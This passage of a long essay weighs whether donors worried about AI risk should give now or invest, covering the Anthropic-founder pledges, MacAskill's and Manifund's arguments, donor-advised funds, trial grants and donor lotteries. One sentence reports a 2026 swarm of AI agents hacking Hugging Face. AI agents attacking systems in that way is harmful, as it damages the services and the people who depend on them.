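These figures assume that a dollar does 1 unit of good at the existing charity today, and Kaufman was thinking of charities he already admired. Dilution is a reason to give early only if the charity is worth funding now. If it is doing nothing useful, a donor achieves nothing by paying for a larger share of its budget, and if it is doing harm, she does more harm by giving before its other supporters arrive.

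### What the new donors have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading before June 2027, the median date in the prediction market Kaufman cited. According to an Associated Press report that KSL carried in November 2026, the company was valued at a record $1.5 trillion at its debut, five times the $300 billion Kaufman had assumed.

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the first sale. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge's value roughly tripled within the year, though no founder promised a larger share. A donor's broad portfolio would have grown far less over the same period.

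Most of this money is still a promise. The table separates the promises from money that has reached charities.

| Source | Amount | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion | They have pledged it |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, about $75 billion at the debut valuation | Anthropic plans to set it aside |
| Anthropic's other employees | Unknown | Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
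| Coefficient Giving, all causes | More than $8 billion since 2014 | It has directed the money to charities |

Some of Anthropic's 5,300 employees already have cash, because the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026. It also matches their gifts of equity with more shares, which is a strong reason to give. But the historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have ever "managed to empty the safe". A commenter on Kaufman's post similarly said that very few young people who suddenly become rich give away millions before they are 40.

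In the best-known estimate, Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, calculated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what people intend to give. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the global development think tank CGD, gives a range of $50 billion to $100 billion a year over the next few years. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, cited Ransohoff's range of $37 billion to $100 billion but wouldn't "bet the farm" on it, given billionaires' record on earlier pledges.

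These figures cover all causes, and nobody seems to have published how much of the money is for AI risk. According to The News' *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*, the Public Benefit Fund's purposes include gifts to nonprofits, payments to communities that lose work to automation, and efforts on complex problems that technology causes. They don't include a fixed share for preventing an AI catastrophe, and the fund still needed stockholders' approval in October 2026.

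Even a small share would matter, because the field is small. If the field spends $500 million a year, which is only a guess, 1.4% of Ransohoff's lower figure would double its spending. On the earlier numbers, that alone would remove nearly all of what a donor whose median date is 2038 would gain by waiting.

One of Kaufman's readers thought the largest funders should already have evened out the difference between years. If they saw the money coming, they would have spent more before the new donors arrived, until a dollar did about as much good then as it would afterwards. Coefficient Giving has moved in that direction. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the trend. But the founders' pledge is now worth more than ten times what Coefficient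 Giving's main funder, Moskovitz, was thought to own in early 2026, so spending everything he had then would still not even out the difference.

Dilution will also vary among groups working on AI risk. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has written that its employees could be a major source of donations for the kinds of groups that might review AI companies' safety claims. METR is one such group. According to Transformer, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and MIRI are unlikely to get much because their aims conflict with Anthropic's business. That is plausible, although Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, has just given MIRI $10 million. The Public Benefit Fund can't pay for lobbying or political campaigns. A donor who favours work that AI employees won't or can't support has much less reason to hurry.

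### MacAskill's case for investing

The philosopher Will MacAskill, who co-founded Giving What We Can with Ord, thinks large donors should do nearly the opposite of what Kaufman advised. He and Tom Davidson work at Forethought, a research group that studies the possible effects of very fast AI progress. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that a donor who expects an intelligence explosion should invest now and spend most of the money while it is happening. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do so much AI research that progress speeds up sharply.

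One reason they give is that investments could grow 10-fold to 100-fold, which they think share prices don't yet reflect. Another is that AI systems that can replace human workers would let charities expand without finding and training staff. They also say intellectual work would become very cheap, so donors who adapted faster than large institutions could get "crazy philanthropic bargains". For example, a donor could direct AI systems to research defences against biological attacks, or what happens inside AI models. Donors would therefore not have to spend everything before AGI arrives.

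Forethought's *Follow our research* lists the episode, dated 30 July 2026, under a title that refers only to large donors. That title fits the argument better, because MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

MacAskill had also shared a draft on the subject with several people, including staff at Manifund, an online platform for funding projects. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, the draft suggested that a large donor might give 5% of the current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's post put the right share at 30% to 50%. Forethought doesn't appear to have published the draft, which was not listed on its *William MacAskill* page in late November 2026, so the 5% may not be his final figure.

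MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% of the current fund per year, and Manifund's is 9% to 15%, if each is spread over the roughly three and a half years from August 2026. The lowest rate in Cook and Corlouer's table was 5%. Dickens planned to give about 20% of his own fund in the first year.

MacAskill thought large donors should still take the good opportunities that exist now, which he put at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He thought they should especially look for spending that would help them give more, and faster, later. He and Davidson also discussed objections to waiting, including that new money might crowd out a donor who waits and that donors' values might change while they save. One remedy for the second would be to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a written constitution.

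### Whether AI shares can outrun other donors

Manifund's first objection is that the new donors already own AI stock. In its example, a donor can give $1 billion this year and supply half of all the funding, or invest it and have $10 billion later. Other people hold stock that could fund $100 billion of giving a year, and that stock will have grown tenfold too. Her $10 billion will then be 1% of the $1 trillion a year their stock could fund. If a donor's impact is proportional to her fraction of the funding, waiting reduces her impact by 98%.

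The size of the return cancels out because everybody owns the same kind of investment. Her share of donors' money falls because people who can't yet sell their stock will later be able to, so the objection would be just as strong if AI stocks never rose again.

Manifund's numbers exaggerate the fall, though. The $100 billion a year is at the top of the estimates for all causes together, while a field in which $1 billion is half the funding must be fairly narrow. If a tenth of the new money went to that field, the donor would later supply about 9% of its funding. If only a hundredth did, she would supply half, as she could now. Manifund is still right that her share would fall, unless almost none of the new money reaches the causes she cares about.

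MacAskill can answer that a share of the funding may be worth more in a later period, when AI systems do most of the work and people make lasting decisions. If waiting cuts a donor's share from 50% to 9%, the later period has to matter about five and a half times as much as this one to justify waiting. If it cuts her share to 1%, the later period has to matter 50 times as much. He might believe that it matters five and a half times as much, or even 50 times, but he needs a reason other than stock market returns.

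The return is also uncertain. A reader of Manifund's post remarked that if such profits were easy to make safely, everyone who agreed with MacAskill should start a rival to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. Investors who held Anthropic shares in early 2026 saw the company's value quadruple within the year, but most donors can only buy in now, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. A tenfold gain would make Anthropic worth $15 trillion, and a hundredfold gain $150 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A donor could still find smaller companies with more room to grow, but she would have to pick the right ones.

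AI shares also tend to do best when other donors have most to give. Suppose a boom and a crash are equally likely. In a boom, AI shares rise tenfold and other donors give 20 times as much as now. In a crash, AI shares lose 80% of their value and other donors give the same as now. A broad fund gains 20% either way. On average, a dollar grows to $5.10 in AI shares and $1.20 in the broad fund. But if doubling total funding halves the good each dollar does, the dollar in AI shares does on average only 0.35 times as much good as a dollar given today, and the dollar in the broad fund does 0.63 times as much. The broad fund does better because it leaves the donor with more money after a crash, when each dollar does more good than in a boom.

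If AI is much less dangerous after a crash, money for AI risk would be less useful then, which changes the comparison between the two investments. On these numbers, AI shares are the better choice if a given fraction of funding matters less than about 44% as much after a crash as in a boom. A donor who believes this has a reason to own AI shares if she waits, but not by itself a reason to wait.

### Whether money or capable organisations will be scarce

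The new donors may find it hard to spend their money well. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts that the money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it. If nothing changes, there will be plenty of money but too few capable organisations to use it, so a dollar given in 2029 will do much less than a dollar that helps build an organisation now.

MacAskill and Davidson expect AI to change this by doing the work of the people whom charities can't hire. A research project that now costs $1 million in salaries might cost $10,000 in computing. Whether a donor would do better to wait for such prices depends on how quickly returns fall. If *η* is 1, the lower price increases the total good done but doesn't change the value of the next dollar. Everyone's dollars buy a hundred times as much research, so the next piece of research is worth a hundredth as much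 as it was.

If *η* is 0.7, cheap research does help her. The hundredfold fall in price makes the next dollar about four times as useful, while a tenfold rise in funding makes it a fifth as useful. Together, these changes make the next dollar about 0.8 times as useful as it is now, before any investment return. AI workers might also lower *η*, if returns fall quickly today mainly because good people are hard to hire. MacAskill's argument is strongest when *η* is low, because a donor could spend a great deal without running out of useful things to fund. She would also gain by acting before other donors noticed the new prices, which is why he and Davidson stress speed.

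Manifund replies that hiring is only one reason organisations grow slowly. They also have to find out what to do, learn to work together, and earn outsiders' trust. Donors need practice too, since they can't evaluate what worked until they have funded it and waited for results. Manifund doubts that people can go quickly from giving away small sums to huge ones. MacAskill had the same worry, and said his case might fail if giving well depends on a series of real-world lessons that no amount of AI labour can speed up.

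The history of Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy helped to start in 2021, supports this reply. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for software developers, and Redwood was one of two key outside groups that OpenAI called in (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). A donor who had saved the money in 2021 couldn't have used it to create a five-year-old organisation that summer. But one success shows only that early giving can work, and some of the groups that donors funded in 2021 presumably achieved little.

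Manifund goes further and says that ordinary giving and giving to prepare for later are nearly the same thing. This is true of a grant to a new team, which becomes more capable as it does research, but not of every gift. General support is unlikely to prepare a charity for anything if the charity hasn't improved in years. Wei Dai's question about where a better organisation would come from is relevant again, because the new donors will mostly have to choose from organisations that others have already started.

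AI also can't easily speed up some physical work. A commenter called Denkenberger gave the examples of building pilot factories and growing crops under nuclear winter conditions. He thought people should do this work well before AGI, because he expected the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher close to its arrival.

### Whether the money would come too late

Manifund's other main worry is that people may have lost their influence by the time MacAskill wants to spend. It objected to his suggestion that an aligned AI, one that reliably does what people intend, could run the donor's foundation. Manifund asked whether donors who wait for much better AI, then give it hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe, are just letting AI take over.

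Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a passage that Denkenberger quoted in August 2026. He thought donors who expect an intelligence explosion should spend as quickly as possible to make it go well. He argued that by the time the investments pay off, the donor will be dead, humanity will have lost, or humanity will be winning, with plenty of money available and the most important chances to help gone. He also objected that investing in AI might speed up the danger. He did not object to people saving for their own use or hedging against different futures.

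His three outcomes leave out the one MacAskill cares about, in which the explosion has begun, nobody has yet won or lost, and a donor can still affect the result. That outcome doesn't have to be likely to justify waiting. Ignoring dilution, a tenfold return makes up for a 90% chance that the money will be useless. Somebody who thinks there is a 20% chance that the money will still be as useful as it is today would expect 2 units from holding a dollar, against 1 from giving it now. Mowshowitz's point about abundant money is a stronger objection to waiting. If other donors' giving has grown even threefold by then, and *η* is 1, the expected value of holding the dollar falls from 2 units to about 0.7.

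His point about speeding up AI depends on how the donor invests. If she buys existing shares on the stock market, her money goes to the previous owner, and $10,000 has no noticeable effect on the price. An investor who puts billions into new shares gives AI companies money to spend on computers, and should count that as a downside of investing.

Carol N (2026) posted Manifund's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. In the comments, Carol N suggested that MacAskill disagrees with Manifund because he thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value. He therefore cares more about reaching one of the best futures than about preventing extinction, and how to reach one may be clearer once the explosion has started. *Better Futures*, a series of essays MacAskill published in August 2025, is about improving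 the futures in which people survive.

Whether preventing extinction or improving the future adds more value depends on how good the future would be if people survive. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, the chance of extinction is 20%, and the average future with survivors is worth 10. Removing the extinction risk adds 2 to the expected value, while raising that average to 15 adds 4. If the average is 90 instead, removing the risk adds 18, while making every future with survivors perfect adds only 8. MacAskill's view is close to the first case, and Carol N takes Mowshowitz to be closer to the second.

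This explains why they disagree about what to fund, but it is a weaker reason to disagree about when to give. A donor who wants to improve the long-run future should wait only if her best chances to do so come later. Some of MacAskill's colleagues have found reasons to think those chances may come early. In a paper on Forethought's *Our research* page, James Tillman argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's AI models could persist in much more powerful ones, through training data, company habits and users' expectations. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that people can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems, and that there are useful things to do now.

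The donor with $10,000 wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, so MacAskill's reason for patience mostly doesn't apply to her. It would apply if she also counted a safe but mediocre future as a catastrophe. The usual definition of existential risk allows this, because it covers more than extinction.

### Why large and small donors should act differently

Much of the gap between 5% and 50% comes from the size of the fund. MacAskill sees good opportunities today for hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the figure is $300 million a year, they would use up about $1 billion by the end of 2029. That is 5% of a $20 billion fund but all of a $1 billion fund. He could give a donor with the smaller fund the opposite advice without changing his mind about AI, returns or deadlines.

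Manifund's 30% to 50% of a $20 billion fund would be $6 billion to $10 billion, or roughly $2 billion to $3 billion a year. Manifund has to show that donors can spend that much well, and its examples aren't very convincing. One is American elections, on which it says people will spend $20 billion in 2026 alone. Wise leaders would be valuable during an intelligence explosion, but by Manifund's own reasoning, a gift to a field with $20 billion in it is already diluted. American charities also can't support candidates, so money in a donor-advised fund is no use for this. Another example is a $100 million gift to Manifund's own programme, which lets chosen individuals decide on grants. The programme may be good, but Manifund has an interest in donors giving soon.

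A large donor's own gifts also reduce how much good each extra dollar does. If other people give $1 billion to a field and she adds another $1 billion in the same year, her last dollar does half as much good as her first. She can avoid some of this loss by spreading her gifts over several years.

The donor with $10,000 doesn't have this problem, but she needs to know whether a large donor would have paid for the same thing anyway. If Coefficient Giving is about to fill a charity's budget, her $10,000 mostly saves Coefficient Giving $10,000, which it can then invest or give to somebody else. Her money makes more difference at a group that large funders have overlooked, won't support, or haven't examined because it is too new. If she has found such a group and thinks it is good, other donors' money is a reason to give this year. If she has found only a weak charity, she should keep looking,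 though she shouldn't expect her savings to buy as much in 2029 as they would today.

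## Ways to act between giving everything now and holding everything back

Besides giving all her money this year or holding all of it, a donor can split it, spend some of it on learning more, or let somebody else decide. Whether she should split it depends mainly on how much she has.

### When to split a gift

A donor with a small gift gains nothing by splitting it between giving now and holding. If she expects AGI around 2030, a dollar she holds is worth about 1.11 units, while a dollar she gives to the incumbent is worth 1 unit. With $10,000, she can expect 11,100 units from holding it all, 10,000 from giving it all and 10,550 from giving half. Splitting yields only about 5% less than holding it all, so it does little harm when she can't tell which option is better.

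Suppose instead that a donor has $5 million, that the charity raises $500,000 a year from other people, and that, as in Kaufman's example, a dollar does half as much good once the year's budget has doubled. If she gives everything this year, the budget grows elevenfold and her last dollar does only an eleventh as much good as her first.

The table compares that with spreading the money over five years, ignoring investment returns. In the last column, there is a 16% chance each year that it becomes too late for money to help.

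| How she spends $5 million | Good done if money stays useful | Good done with a 16% yearly chance that it's too late |
|---|---|---|
| All this year | 1.2 million units | 1.2 million units |
| $1 million a year | 2.7 million units | 2.0 million units |
| $1.6 million this year, falling to $0.5 million in year five | 2.7 million units | 2.05 million units |

Spreading donations over time is far better than making one enormous gift, even with a serious deadline. The deadline only moves the spending earlier, and the exact schedule matters much less than spreading the money out.

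Large donors also find it hard to spend quickly, even when they want to. In *How America's Most Generous Philanthropists Are Giving Big*, Sakaue, Lewis-LaMonica and colleagues (2024) studied 52 American foundations that had publicly committed to spending everything. 60% had finished, and the median time was ten years. The Hazen Foundation, with only $22 million, took about five years. A large donor who wants to finish before 2030 therefore can't take three years to decide how to start.

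Foundations with established grantees can more easily speed up their giving. The Associated Press article *Marguerite Casey Foundation plans to give at least $50M annually* reports that the foundation gave away $130 million in 2025, about 15% of its endowment, when most foundations pay out about 5%. Its grants typically cover a quarter of a charity's budget for five years. A large donor could fund a weak AI-risk charity in the same way, keeping it running while saving most of her money for something better.

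### Caution and moral uncertainty

A cautious donor may want to split even $10,000. Suppose the existing charity is certain to do 1 unit of good per dollar, while a held dollar has a 37% chance of doing 3 units and otherwise does nothing. If she measures success by the square root of the good she does, so that each further unit counts for less than the last, her best choice is to give about $8,900 now and hold $1,100, even though holding everything would do more good on average.

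A donor who cares about the danger seems to have little reason to measure success by how steady her giving record is. A steadier record comforts her but doesn't help the people at risk. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion is worth the same to them whether or not her other gifts achieved anything. Caution makes more sense for a donor who supplies half the field's money, because that donor's mistakes could leave the whole field with the wrong organisations.

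Moral uncertainty is a better reason to split. A donor might be 70% confident that preventing extinction matters most, because it would save so many future people, and 30% confident that she owes more to people alive today. She could multiply the value of each option under each view by her confidence in that view, then choose the option with the highest total. But this method will usually send all her money to one cause, and the view with the largest numbers tends to determine the choice even when she thinks it is probably wrong. It also requires a common scale for measuring value under both views, which may not exist.

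She could instead split the money in proportion to her confidence in each view, setting aside $7,000 for AI risk and $3,000 for health care. Good health charities already exist, so she can give the $3,000 to one today and hold the $7,000 for later.

### How a donor-advised fund works in practice

An American donor who decides to wait will probably use a donor-advised fund. According to the IRS, she can advise the fund's sponsor on both grants and investments. She can't negotiate firmer control and keep the tax deduction, because the deduction requires the sponsor to acknowledge in writing that it has exclusive legal control of the money (ThinkAdvisor, 2024).

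Fees matter most to a donor who is nearly indifferent between giving and waiting. Uncle Kam's *DAF Pros and Cons* (2025), a guide for wealthy taxpayers, gives a range of 0.5% to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, the value of waiting falls from 1.11 units to about 1.05 for the donor who expects AGI around 2030. Her choice of investments matters more. If she leaves the money in cash that only keeps up with inflation, waiting is worth about 0.93 units, and she should give to the incumbent.

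Small donors have a minor tax reason to give directly. A new deduction for Americans who don't itemise excludes gifts to donor-advised funds, according to an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The deduction covers at most $1,000 a year for a single person, so it shouldn't determine what a donor does with $10,000.

Federal law sets no deadline for paying out the money in an individual donor-advised fund account. Fortune (2024) reported that the IRS couldn't impose one without Congress. Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley proposed a 15-year limit for standard accounts, but their bill stalled, and PG Calc's *The State of Play* (2026) describes major new charity legislation as highly unlikely in the current Congress. The government proposed other rules for these funds in November 2023, mostly about definitions and taxes on improper grants. They were still not final in May 2026,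 according to the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*. Sponsors can set their own policies for idle accounts, so a donor who may wait for years should read the agreement first.

The donor may also have trouble funding a very new organisation. The Council on Foundations describes a 20% tax on sponsors that make grants for non-charitable purposes or fail to supervise certain grants as required. A sponsor may therefore refuse to fund a group that isn't yet a registered charity. An existing charity can solve this by housing the group, as MIRI did for AI Impacts, but the donor might then have to send her money through the same charity she had decided not to fund.

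### Whether sponsors overrule donors

In 2012 Muehlhauser looked into Vanguard, Schwab and Fidelity and stopped worrying that sponsors would overrule donors. In 2026 the charities affiliated with all three firms stopped donors from giving to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, after the Justice Department indicted it for fraud in April. No court had convicted it, and the IRS hadn't revoked its tax-exempt status. Simani (2026), in *Wall Street’s Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities*, examined how sponsors treated dozens of charities and found that some applied their policies inconsistently. They kept funding other institutions in serious legal trouble, and often gave neither a clear reason for a refusal nor a way to appeal. A former general counsel of Vanguard Charitable told Simani that sponsors were protecting their own reputations.

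Muehlhauser's concession is still reasonable for an ordinary charity, since these sponsors pay grants to a great many organisations and refuse few of them. But he and Karnofsky were thinking of a small research group that hardly anyone in government had heard of. An AI-risk charity that campaigns against government policy or faces a federal investigation could be at greater risk of a freeze. Karnofsky added that donors could easily test whether a sponsor would pay, but a small test grant would only show what the sponsor does now, and the donor needs to know what it will do in several years.

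She can limit the risk by choosing a sponsor that publishes clear rules and moving the account if it changes them. *A Toolkit for DAF Holders*, by Free Your DAF, a campaign against the freeze, says switching sponsors is easier than most people realise. Even a 5% chance that the sponsor refuses the grant she eventually wants would cost her no more than the highest of the fees above.

### How long the money stays in these accounts

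Critics of donor-advised funds complain that money sits in them for years, and defenders answer with the overall payout rate. TaxProf Blog's *The DAF Boom, in Political Context* quotes figures from an annual survey showing that the funds granted $64.89 billion in fiscal 2024, or 25.3% of what they had held a year earlier. Donors put in $89.64 billion over the same period, so the total still grew. The grants were about 20% of the assets at the end of the year.

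Accounts vary widely around that average. If one donor pays out half her balance in a year and another with the same balance pays out nothing, their combined rate is 25%. Sakaue and colleagues cite a median payout rate of only 9%. An account that paid out 9% a year and earned 5% would take about 17 years to shrink by half, which is far too slow for anyone worried about 2030.

The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of Charitable Giving and Donor Advised Funds* (2012) tried to study individual accounts by looking at sponsors that had only one, and found that 53% of these sponsors made no grants in 2008. Sponsors with a single account are unusual, and 2008 was a bad year for investments, so the figure may not apply to typical donors. It also doesn't separate people who have forgotten about their accounts from those waiting for a better charity.

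An account holder can make it less likely that her plans are forgotten. eJewishPhilanthropy's *Philanthropy's $328 billion blind spot* says that people with these accounts often have no board, staff or co-trustee who knows what they intended, and recommends writing a short letter and discussing it with whoever will inherit the right to advise. A donor waiting for a better AI-risk charity could use the letter to record what kind of organisation she is waiting for, the date she will stop waiting, and where the money should go if she dies first.

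### Paying for research

A donor can also spend part of her money on finding out which charities are good. Suppose the existing charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, and a new one is equally likely to do 0 or 3. Without research, she should choose the new charity and expect 1.5 units per dollar. If research would reveal which it does, she could fund the new charity if it does 3 and the existing one if it does 0, for an average of 2 units per dollar donated.

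To a donor with $10,000, that research is worth up to $2,500, because the remaining $7,500 would then do as much good as the full $10,000 would have done without it. To a donor with $1 million, it is worth up to $250,000. A serious investigation costs about the same whatever the donor's budget, so it suits large donors or groups of small ones who split the cost. Real research is worth less than these figures because it won't reveal the whole truth.

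Small donors can do some of the work of comparing charities themselves. Dickens used to give to the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research group, partly to "pay them to think about cause prioritization so I don't have to". In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), he compared AI policy organisations himself. He had come to think he was qualified to judge them after seeing poor results from groups whose social skills he had once trusted over his own.

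He also built a rough model in which a donation to policy work did about three times as much good as one to technical research. More pessimistic assumptions raised the ratio above 1,000. It fell below 1 if there was close to a 50% chance that researchers would make AI safe without government help. He had already chosen policy before building the model, and he said he would have changed the model if its result had contradicted his choice. A model like this is more useful for finding which assumption a donor's choice depends on than for making the choice. Building one requires only time, and it suits a donor who expects to give for many years and can reuse what she learns.

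### A small trial grant

A trial grant lets a donor test the existing charity directly before deciding whether to give more. Unlike a conditional pledge, it pays the charity before the work is done, so it can also help a group with no savings.

Suppose a donor with $10,000 thinks there is a 25% chance that the existing charity would do 4 units of good per dollar and a 75% chance that it would do nothing. Giving would then do 1 unit per dollar on average, slightly less than the 1.11 she expects from holding her money. She could instead give $1,000 now as a test and wait a year, during which the other $9,000 would lose 16% of its power to do good. If the test always gives the right answer, she can expect about 14,900 units from the $10,000, compared with 11,100 from holding it all.

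The gain nearly disappears if the test is too easy. When a useless charity has a 50% chance of passing, the expected total is only about 11,700 units. Milestones such as "publish a report" or "hold a workshop" are nearly worthless as tests because almost any charity can meet them. The donor and the charity would do better to agree in writing on a specific research question, a date, and an outside expert who will judge the answer. Open Philanthropy's one-year grant to MIRI in 2016 came close to such a trial, since the much bigger grant that followed was based largely on an outside expert's review.

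Trial grants also take up the charity's time. At SI's salaries in 2011, $1,000 bought between three and seven days of one person's work, and a special report to the donor could have used up much of that. Trial grants therefore suit donors who can offer at least a few months' salary. Donors with less can read the work that larger donors have already paid for.

### Donor lotteries

Small donors can get some of the advantages of a large donor by entering a donor lottery. Each puts money into a pot, and a random draw picks one donor to decide where all the money goes. Shulman and Christiano ran one for effective altruists over the winter of 2016–17.

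If fifty people each put $10,000 into a donor lottery, each has a 2% chance of directing the $500,000 pot. On average, each donor therefore directs $10,000, the same amount she put in.

The winner has a much stronger reason to do research. In the example with the new group, suppose a proper investigation costs $5,000. A donor acting alone shouldn't pay for it, since her remaining $5,000 would do 10,000 units of good, while giving all $10,000 without research would do 15,000. The lottery winner can pay for the investigation and still have $495,000 to give, which would do 990,000 units of good, compared with 750,000 if she gave the whole pot without research. Each donor who enters has a 2% chance of winning, so she can expect to do 19,800 units of good, almost a third more than she could alone. The lottery also requires only one person to investigate, while fifty donors acting separately might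 each repeat the same work.

The lottery doesn't change how much money each donor can expect to direct. Somebody with poor judgment might win, but on average he will direct no more than the $10,000 he would have spent badly anyway. A better objection is that $500,000 may be more than one small charity can use well, although the winner can divide it among several or spend it over several years.

Winning the lottery could also give a small donor enough money to attract a founder. But 49 of the 50 donors end up with nothing to give, which a donor who wants to be sure her own money helped will dislike. A lottery suits a donor who cares only about the total good done and would do the research if she won.

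### Pooled funds and regrantors

A donor who doesn't want to do the research, even with $500,000 to give, can use a pooled fund, whose managers choose the grants. A donor with $10,000 would probably use Effective Altruism Funds or Manifund's regrantors, since Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund work mainly with much richer donors. Regrantors are individuals who each decide how to spend a budget.

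Fund managers can save a donor a lot of time. For a donor who expects AGI around 2030, waiting was worse than giving now if she needed two years to recognise a good new charity. Managers who read applications all year may recognise one within months, and can pay for its first year before it has a public record. Even if the fund spent 5% of her money on its own costs, she would keep most of the advantage of acting sooner.

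A donor who gives to a fund gives up the choice of charity and usually the choice of when to spend. Because the field is small, fund managers may know many of the applicants personally, and friendship can make it harder to refuse a weak proposal. A donor who wants to avoid supporting MIRI, the existing charity, should read a fund's past grants before giving, since some funds, including the Effective Altruism fund, have supported it.
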